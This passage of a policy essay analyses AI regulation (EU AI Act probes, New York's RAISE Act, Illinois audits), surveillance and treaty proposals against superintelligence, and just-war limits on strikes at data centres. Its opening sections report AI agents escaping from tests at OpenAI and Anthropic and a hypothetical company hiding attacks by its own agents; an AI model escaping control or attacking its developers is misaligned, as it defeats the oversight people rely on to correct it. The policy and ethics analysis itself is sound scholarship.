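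So far the Commission has only asked questions. It made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the agents that had escaped from tests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received their answers on 24 November and had imposed no penalty by early December. Unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* expect formal proceedings in December or January.

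A case against the two companies would test how far the AI Act reaches. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether it covers the attacks. The Act exempts some research, and the agents escaped while the companies were testing them. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, the Commission will have little power over models during testing, when they can evidently already do harm.

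Even a clear duty to report incidents depends on what the companies notice. Virkkunen said companies had filed reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. An open letter described in Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because its most demanding rules rely on what companies declare about themselves. It also calls for the Commission to be ready to go as far as fines and removal from the market. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

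Heavier enforcement could also have costs outside the AI industry. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. If he responded to a large fine with tariffs, European exporters that had nothing to do with AI would bear some of the cost.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide sales, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This harm is serious but not catastrophic, and the ban takes away almost nothing that users have a right to. Removing a general-purpose model would be much harder to justify, because hospitals, schools and businesses that had done nothing wrong would lose it too.

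### New York's and Illinois's laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Every developer of such models must publish a report when it releases a new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also register, publish a safety framework and review it every year.

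New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's similar law, SB 53. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must warn a public authority within 24 hours. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This matters because a company may run its most capable model for months before releasing it.

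The largest fine for a repeat violation is $3 million. A company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in that much in about half an hour, so the fine alone would not have changed Ash's decision. Publicity may be a stronger sanction, since investors and customers would learn that a company had hidden an attack by its own agents. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson wouldn't explain how the state will act against companies that fail to register. The state cannot begin enforcing the law until it takes effect, so there is no enforcement record yet.

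Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and has similar requirements, but adds independent audits of whether companies comply. An audit is more intrusive than disclosure because an outsider examines the company's records instead of relying on what the company reports. How much an audit adds depends on the auditor's independence, because if developers can choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who reports too many faults may lose the client.

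Compliance costs are hard to measure, but they can be illustrated. Suppose these state laws require a developer to employ 20 people at $300,000 each, or $6 million a year. That is 1.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but only about 0.01% for one that takes in $50 billion. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no help in estimating what a safety framework would cost one developer.

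Congress may still override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Democrats will control both houses from January but will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

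### Whether states have a duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They claim only that experts can't rule extinction out, not that it is likely. Under the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, states can't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone measures against harm that could be irreversible. They regard this as a general principle of international law and combine it with the human right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. If both steps hold, a government that waits for proof that AI is dangerous before regulating it is already failing in its duty.

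The legal step is open to dispute because, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. It is also unclear how likely a harm must be to trigger the duty. If any chance above zero is enough, states must regulate a vast number of activities, but if the chance must be substantial, the argument needs the probability estimates it was meant to avoid.

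The bigger problem for a government with a limited budget is that the argument doesn't rank AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. All three threaten the right to life irreversibly, so states are obliged to act on each of them. The argument also doesn't determine how much compulsion is required, so a government might claim that a disclosure law is enough while a campaigner might demand a ban. A state that ignored the duty would be in much the same position as a company that broke the White House accord, because no international body could easily force it to comply.

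Druzin and colleagues also wrote that existing rules did not address AI as a threat to human existence. That is less true now that New York requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, although its law calls for disclosure rather than proof of safety.

### The case against early regulation

One objection is that regulation delays benefits. This objection is stronger for longer delays. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a year. If an audit delayed the model by ten days, about 27 people would die whom it would have saved. The audit would still be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by more than 1 in 3.7 million. A 20-year halt would lead to 20,000 such deaths, so it would have to lower the probability by more than 1 in 5,000.

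Barnett and Scher (2025) accept a cost of the second kind. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks extinction is likely if AI development continues as it is now. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they want governments to build the means to halt advanced AI everywhere, and they expect a halt might have to last decades. They list fast economic benefits and ease of implementation as advantages of light regulation, but rate it extremely unsafe because companies would race and dangerous models would spread. The ratings are their own judgments, so someone who thinks the danger is a thousand times smaller can accept their reasoning and still prefer an audit law.

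Another objection is that rules entrench large firms, which can afford more lawyers. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warns that inconsistent state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses. This is a good objection to fifty different state rules about chatbots, but a weaker one to the RAISE Act, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up that trains a very large model still has to report incidents, though, and a growing company's duties will increase suddenly when it crosses the revenue threshold.

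Critics may also call regulation premature because nobody knows which safeguards will work on future systems. The World Internet Conference says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood. This uncertainty is mainly a reason to avoid detailed technical requirements. Incident reports and audits help people find out what is going wrong, so lawmakers who wait for better evidence before requiring them may never get it.

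### A dollar for research or a dollar for advocacy

A private funder can't compel anybody, but it can pay for research that makes AI safer or for advocacy that leads to binding rules. Suppose it has $10 million, and spending it on a campaign would add two percentage points to the chance of a law requiring companies to spend $500 million a year on safety for five years. The campaign would add an expected $50 million of safety spending, five times as much as a research grant. But if nine tenths of the companies' spending goes on useless paperwork, the campaign would produce only an expected $5 million of useful work, half as much as the grant.

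The fivefold advantage also depends on counting only the funder's money. The companies and their customers would pay the $50 million, so the campaign's full expected cost is $60 million. At that cost, it buys slightly less safety work per dollar than the grant does, even if none of the spending is wasted. The funder may reply that companies ought to pay for dangers they create. That is a fairness reason to prefer the law, but it doesn't make the safety work cheaper.

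A law can also stop competitors from undercutting a careful company, which a research grant usually can't do. In the Ash and Birch example, a credible penalty would move each company from $2 billion to $10 billion and protect the public. Research can sometimes have the same effect. If a new technique cut the profit a company lost by being careful from $6 billion to $3 billion, each company would adopt it whatever the other did, because carelessness adds $4 billion to its own losses. Research also makes rules more useful. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised, but researchers have to find out whether those tests detect a dangerous model.

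The evidence on advocacy consists mostly of individual bills. In Utah, a bill on safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Connecticut, CCIA asked the governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. Colorado passed a strong law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement lacked many of the safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A funder should therefore discount a campaign for the chance that a law passes and doesn't last. If that chance were one half, the $50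 million in the example would fall to about $25 million.

A campaign can also produce the opposite of what its donors wanted. Donors who paid for efforts in the summer of 2026 to get the original FRONTIER Act through Congress might have helped override the stricter parts of New York's and Illinois's laws. Safety research carries a similar risk, since some safety techniques also make models more capable.

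These cases don't show how much a dollar of advocacy changed the chance of a law passing, because nobody can observe the same legislature without the campaign. The return on research is no better measured, since models of safety spending rely on judgment rather than the results of past grants. A funder can still check some intermediate results, such as whether developers adopted a technique it funded and, from January 2027, whether New York's law leads companies to disclose incidents they would otherwise have kept private.

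## Proposals to prevent catastrophe by surveillance or military force

New York can fine a large AI developer that hides an incident, but it has no power over a laboratory in a country without such a law, or over a person working in secret. Some researchers have therefore asked what it would take to stop every dangerous project in the world. Their answers include watching people who have done nothing wrong and, as a last resort, bombing data centres.

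### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, he imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the method secret for long. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today.

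The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over ten years. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the crimes that nearly everyone condemns, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

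Bostrom describes four ways a technology could lead to devastation in these conditions:

- It makes mass destruction easy, like the glass-and-battery bomb.
- It gives powerful states a reason to do terrible damage, for example because whoever attacks first wins. A race to build superintelligence could also fit here, if a careful developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose to someone more reckless.
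- It rewards millions of people for doing slight damage that adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- It destroys civilisation by accident. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. In 1954, American scientists predicted that a new bomb would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15.

Bostrom argues that stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, so he would slow only the most dangerous lines of research. He also doubts that making people less destructive would help much. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to use a civilization-destroying technology would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5–10%, because some of these weapons might need only one willing user. He concludes that the only general remedies left are policing that stops nearly every attempt in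 advance and global governance strong enough to restrain states.

Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software looks for suspicious activity, and officers review what it flags. At $140 a person, it would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, around 1% of world output. Some states might refuse to adopt it because they value privacy. Bostrom compares such a state to one that shelters pirates, and thinks an effective global authority could compel it to take part.

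He doesn't conclude that anyone should build this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and claims only that it gives a reason for surveillance and global governance, though other reasons may outweigh it. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

### Surveillance and the risk of tyranny

The obvious objection to universal surveillance is that a government able to see everything could crush all opposition, and a tyranny that nobody can overthrow is itself an existential catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of technological devastation this century, and surveillance would halve it. If permanent tyranny is as bad as the devastation, surveillance is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than five percentage points. If tyranny is five times as bad, the increase must be less than one point. Nobody can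 measure either probability accurately enough to tell whether surveillance would meet these limits.

Bostrom himself discusses the danger of tyranny. He concedes that even a system kept on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress. He suggests designing the system so that it works only when several independent bodies agree, and argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more brutal one in a crisis. But he does not settle how likely these safeguards are to work, and the case for surveillance largely depends on that.

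A further objection is that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. The black ball is something nobody has invented yet, so decades without a disaster would not show that the surveillance was unnecessary. A person could build a weapon in any place that remained private. Bostrom expects that if easy nuclear bombs had already destroyed several cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that means 800,000 innocent prisoners. If each plotter would otherwise destroy a city, the same reasoning would justify jailing a thousand innocent people for each one. The Patriot Act's surveillance system is a much milder example of such powers outlasting the emergency that led to them.

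He can reply that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that almost everyone strongly condemns. But officials could go beyond what the argument justifies, because cameras that let them watch someone assemble a bomb would also let them watch someone print a political leaflet.

Making the argument conditional on the hypothesis also gives less protection than it seems to. Bostrom points out that a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build. A government that accepts this has to start building before it knows whether the hypothesis is true. More limited measures avoid much of this problem. For instance, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone, so that nobody needs their own DNA synthesis machine.

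### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published draft rules for the global governance of AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They accept that neither government is ready to agree to this.

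The draft limits the number of computing operations a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban's threshold is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which New York's RAISE Act begins to apply. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ban's threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not retrain them extensively.

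States would also have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check how owners use the chips, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory. Researchers would submit to interviews, and whistleblowers could get asylum. Each country could face up to 20 inspections of suspected secret sites a year, and would have to open a site within 24 hours.

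But these surprise inspections need the consent of every member of an executive council, whose original members are the United States and China. Under the draft, either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory, and the other would then have to rely on spies and satellites.

The draft restricts research as well as chips, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two thirds every year. To keep the same level of protection, the coalition would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. It would eventually have to monitor people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. They would rather ban the research that makes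 this necessary. Critics of surveillance worry that security measures keep expanding, and this is an example, since the coalition would have to monitor either more computers or more scientists.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is more likely to end in tyranny because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison depends on how soon anyone could build a superintelligence that obeys its owners. If that is decades away, the risk of governments abusing the treaty's powers comes sooner.

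### When the treaty would allow force

If a state or private group breaks the limits, the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Members must have credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and force must be a last resort. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may not annex territory or use the danger as a pretext for regime change. They must publish the purpose of the action and the conditions for ending it, and stop when the threat is gone.

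A country that joins the treaty accepts in advance that others may launch air strikes against it, and promises not to retaliate, so a strike on a member would rest partly on consent. The draft also authorises strikes against countries that never joined, and denies them large groups of AI chips. Because those countries have agreed to none of this, strikes on them would be purely coercive.

Even a country that has joined the treaty can't easily withdraw its consent. To leave, it must give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its large groups of chips, and it can still be attacked afterwards if it works towards superintelligence. If one country's superintelligence would endanger everyone, as Scher and colleagues think, a real right to leave would defeat the treaty's purpose. A government can also sign the treaty without the consent of the people who live beside the data centre.

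### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Countries might also restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Barnett and Scher discuss a similar scenario, in which the threat of sabotage alone might keep AI development slow.

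The name recalls nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. But a state that fears a rival's superintelligence has to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so it must judge how far the project has got. Barnett and Scher point out that, for this to work, AI projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet insecure enough for foreign governments to watch their progress and disrupt them.

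The threat of sabotage also deters a government less when it values success more. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and its government values success at $500 billion. The threat deters the government only if it thinks sabotage is more than 80% likely to work. If it values success at $2 trillion, the figure rises to 95%. A state that expects superintelligence to bring world dominance may therefore keep trying even when most attempts would fail.

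Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate both risks as low under an internationally agreed halt. These ratings are judgments, not measurements, and Scher also helped write the draft treaty. The low rating for war seems optimistic if an important country refuses to join the halt and the others have promised to stop that country.

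### Reasons to expect or doubt a preventive war over AI

A government might attack a rival's AI project because it fears domination, even if it doesn't expect anyone to lose control of the technology. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reduce this fear. Rivals may worry that advanced AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way in everything. They may also worry that the United States would then "trample" them or threaten their survival as states. Patell and Guest accept that such an advantage is speculative and that the fear of it could still start a war.

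The natural remedy is a promise not to trample anyone's interests, but such a promise about superintelligence is hard to believe. The country making it would later be far more powerful, so a financial penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial once AI had made that country vastly richer. Its leaders or their aims may also change, and even a sincere president can't vouch for a successor.

The rivals' uncertainty makes the task easier. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that America would get it if so, and a 40% chance that America would then trample others. The combined chance is 10%. If the rival would go to war whenever the combined chance was 8% or higher, America needs only to lower the chance that it would trample others from 40% to 30%, which brings the combined chance to 7.5%. Patell and Guest note that during the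 Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some ability to win a nuclear war.

Such assurances address only the fear of domination. A government that expects an American superintelligence to escape human control would not be reassured by a promise that America will use it kindly. It would need evidence that the project was safe or had stopped.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country racing for advanced AI risks losing to its rival, provoking a war, and helping to create a system that nobody can control. They give several reasons to doubt that such a war would take the form of a preventive attack. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and hacking or bombing might not be enough to end a large AI programme. The two leading countries,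 America and China, also both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless.

But there are also reasons to expect a war. States have gone to war because they feared that a rival was about to overtake them, and the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might think they would win. The danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where war between the United States and China is already possible. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, and want the United States to work on safety instead of provoking a race.

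On this evidence, a preventive attack seems unlikely while most leaders doubt that superintelligence is near. Warnings could change that, because a leader who comes to believe that a rival's project might kill everyone has more reason to order a strike, as well as more reason to sign a treaty.

Rendall and colleagues also suggest that AI may already be speeding up its own development, because coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. The draft treaty assumes that existing models can't contribute much to building superintelligence. If that is no longer true, inspectors would have to monitor not only the training of new models but also what existing ones are doing, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder.

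### Testing a strike against the just-war conditions

Suppose a nuclear-armed country outside the coalition is training a model far above the treaty's limit, and a coalition member is considering an air strike on the data centre. The draft's words "necessary and proportionate" match two of the just-war conditions, but a just war has to meet all of them.

Preventing human extinction is plainly a just cause for using force against a project that might cause it. The draft, however, presumes that any unauthorised work above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. This would include a company that trained a translation model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, although dozens of models of that size already exist and none has caused human extinction. A breach of the limit can justify an inspection, but a strike needs evidence that the particular project is dangerous. The draft also describes such strikes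 as "pre-emptive" self-defence, but a strike made when no attack is under way or imminent is preventive, and has a much weaker claim to be self-defence.

Legitimate authority is doubtful too. The draft lets one member act alone and has the council review the action afterwards. The council normally decides by consensus, so the United States could apparently block a finding that its own strike was excessive. The target country also never accepted the council's authority. Approval from the Security Council would be a better basis, but the target or one of its allies might have a veto there.

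To show right intention, the attacker would have to accept the same limits. If it bombed a rival's project and continued its own, it would gain a lead in the race and leave much of the danger in place.

Hitting the building is not enough for a reasonable prospect of success, because the country may have copied the model elsewhere and its researchers would still know how to train another. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computing a developer needs by two thirds a year. At that rate, a strike that destroyed two thirds of a country's AI chips would set it back by only about a year if its research continued, even if it replaced none of them. Israel's raid on Osirak prompted a larger, secret weapons programme, which suggests that an attack can also make a government more determined.

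Discrimination may be easier to satisfy. Soldiers can aim at chips or power lines instead of people, and could strike when few staff are present. But data centres are often near cities, and the same buildings may run hospital records or payment systems. The draft treaty asks members to keep AI chips apart from other computers, but this is meant to make monitoring easier, and a country outside the treaty has no duty to do it. The draft also tells attackers to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves commanders a lot of discretion.

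### Proportionality when both outcomes are uncertain

Suppose the project has a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and the strike would remove a fifth of that risk. The strike would then lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives in expectation. Suppose it also has a 3% chance of starting a war that kills 2 billion people, an expected loss of 60 million lives. The few hundred people who might die in the data centre hardly affect the total.

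If deaths caused and deaths prevented count equally, the strike does more good than harm, by 20 million lives. At a harm weight, w, of 1.5, the 60 million deaths count as 90 million, and the strike fails by 10 million. The two sides balance when w is about 1.33. Small changes in the guesses matter just as much, as these figures in millions of expected lives show:

| Assumption | Lives saved | Deaths in war | Balance at w = 1 | Balance at w = 1.5 |
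|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 60 | +20 | −10 |
| Extinction risk of 4% | 64 | 60 | +4 | −26 |
| Extinction risk of 3% | 48 | 60 | −12 | −42 |
| Strike removes a tenth of the risk | 40 | 60 | −20 | −50 |
| 2% chance of war | 80 | 40 | +40 | +20 |
| 5% chance of war | 80 | 100 | −20 | −70 |

A change of two percentage points in either probability is enough to reverse the verdict at w = 1, and real disagreements are much larger. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. If we used these estimates as the risk from the project, the strike would save 6 million or 160 million lives, respectively. Since both estimates cover all AI over many decades, the risk from one project should be lower.

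The sum also leaves out response risk. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the country rebuilds in secret and with less care, and that this rebuilding would add two percentage points to the risk of extinction. That adds 40 million expected deaths, so the strike falls short by 20 million lives even at w = 1.

It is debatable whether w should apply to every death in the war. If the other country's missiles kill most of the victims, its leaders bear much of the responsibility. But the attacker knew its strike might provoke retaliation, and the people who die had no more say in the strike than the people living next to the data centre. Someone who gave the deaths from retaliation no extra weight could accept the strike on the original figures, but the margin would be much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

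Counting future generations would make the one-point cut in extinction risk vastly more valuable, and would seem to justify a strike almost regardless of how heavily its harm is weighted. A government could then defend nearly any attack by guessing the probability, unless it also had to show good evidence for it, as with a threshold constraint.

### Necessity against other responses to the project

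A proportionate strike can still be unnecessary if the government has a better way to stop the project. Suppose the coalition could cut off the country's chip supply and offer it supervised access to chips if it halted. This would lower the extinction risk by 0.7 points, compared with one point for the strike, and have a 0.2% chance of starting the war. In expectation, it would save 56 million lives and lose 4 million, a net gain of 52 million. The strike's net gain is only 20 million, so it isn't necessary even at w = 1.

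Time pressure can reverse this comparison. If the country will finish its model next month and the chip embargo needs a year to work, the embargo might cut the risk by only 0.1 points, for a net gain of 4 million. The strike would then look better at w = 1. The argument that a strike is necessary may therefore depend on an intelligence estimate of when a secret project will succeed. The draft treaty lets members skip sanctions in an emergency, which gives a government that already wants to attack a reason to declare one. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq before weapons inspectors had finished their work.

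An attacker with its own AI project could instead offer to stop that project if the other country stops its own. Unless it has made that offer seriously, it can't claim that force is its last resort.

### Necessity against other uses of the resources

On Oberman's revised view of necessity, the government must also consider saving lives from other dangers. The strike's financial cost matters little in this comparison. If the strike costs $5 billion, the same sum spent on global health at $5,000 a life would save a million people, compared with the strike's net gain of 20 million at w = 1. The health programme would save more lives on balance only if w were above about 1.32, and at 1.33 the strike is no longer proportionate anyway.

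Cooperation with the other country may be a much more valuable resource. Suppose the two governments are close to a nuclear arms agreement that would lower the chance of a war killing 2 billion people by 1.5 percentage points. The agreement would save 30 million lives in expectation, and a strike would end the talks. On the standard view, the agreement isn't an alternative to the strike, because it does nothing about AI. On Oberman's view, it is an alternative, and the strike is unnecessary because the agreement would save more people than the strike without killing anybody.

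This doesn't depend on his more disputed claim that saving one group of strangers can substitute for saving another. A nuclear war and an uncontrolled AI threaten many of the same people, just as the stroke and the poison both threaten Victim in his example. Someone at risk from both has little reason to care which danger her government reduces, as long as her chance of survival rises by the same amount.

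If the government could both carry out the strike and get the arms agreement, the agreement would no longer be a reason not to strike. Getting both seems unlikely, because the country it bombed would have to sign the agreement.

### Whether AI developers are liable to attack

The engineers in the data centre aren't trying to kill anyone, unlike the men who push a boulder at their victims, intending to kill them and knowing that they probably will. Most of the engineers probably expect their work to cure diseases or make money, and on the figures above there is a 95% chance that it won't destroy humanity.

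Good intentions don't settle whether force is justified. Suppose a demolition contractor learns that his next explosion has a one-in-twenty chance of bringing down the occupied block of flats next door, and he goes ahead anyway. The police may surely use some force to stop him, because he has chosen to impose a serious risk on people who never agreed to it. It is harder to say whether they may kill him, though they certainly may not if they can cut the wire to the explosives instead.

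The case against an AI engineer is weaker. Informed people disagree about whether the danger is one in twenty or one in a thousand, so she may honestly and reasonably think it is tiny. She is also one of many contributors. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies. If she resigned, the project would probably continue, and she may not even know how her code fits into it. A director who has read the warnings, hidden the test results and ordered the training to continue is much more responsible.

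The treaty could make some developers more liable. An engineer in a member country who secretly helps to train a banned model knows that her government has forbidden it as a threat to everyone. An engineer who does the same work in a country that refused to sign may not be breaking any law. Her work is just as dangerous, but she has less reason to think it is wrong.

So a few senior people may be liable to some harm, at least if they understand the danger and nothing milder would stop them. Their liability could matter a great deal in choosing between arrests, sabotage and a raid on the building, but it matters very little to the case for a strike that might start a nuclear war. Even if 200 people died in the data centre and all of them were liable, the strike would still cause 60 million expected deaths among people who had nothing to do with the project. Those deaths would need a lesser-evil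 justification, and saving 80 million people while causing 60 million deaths leaves too small a margin for one.
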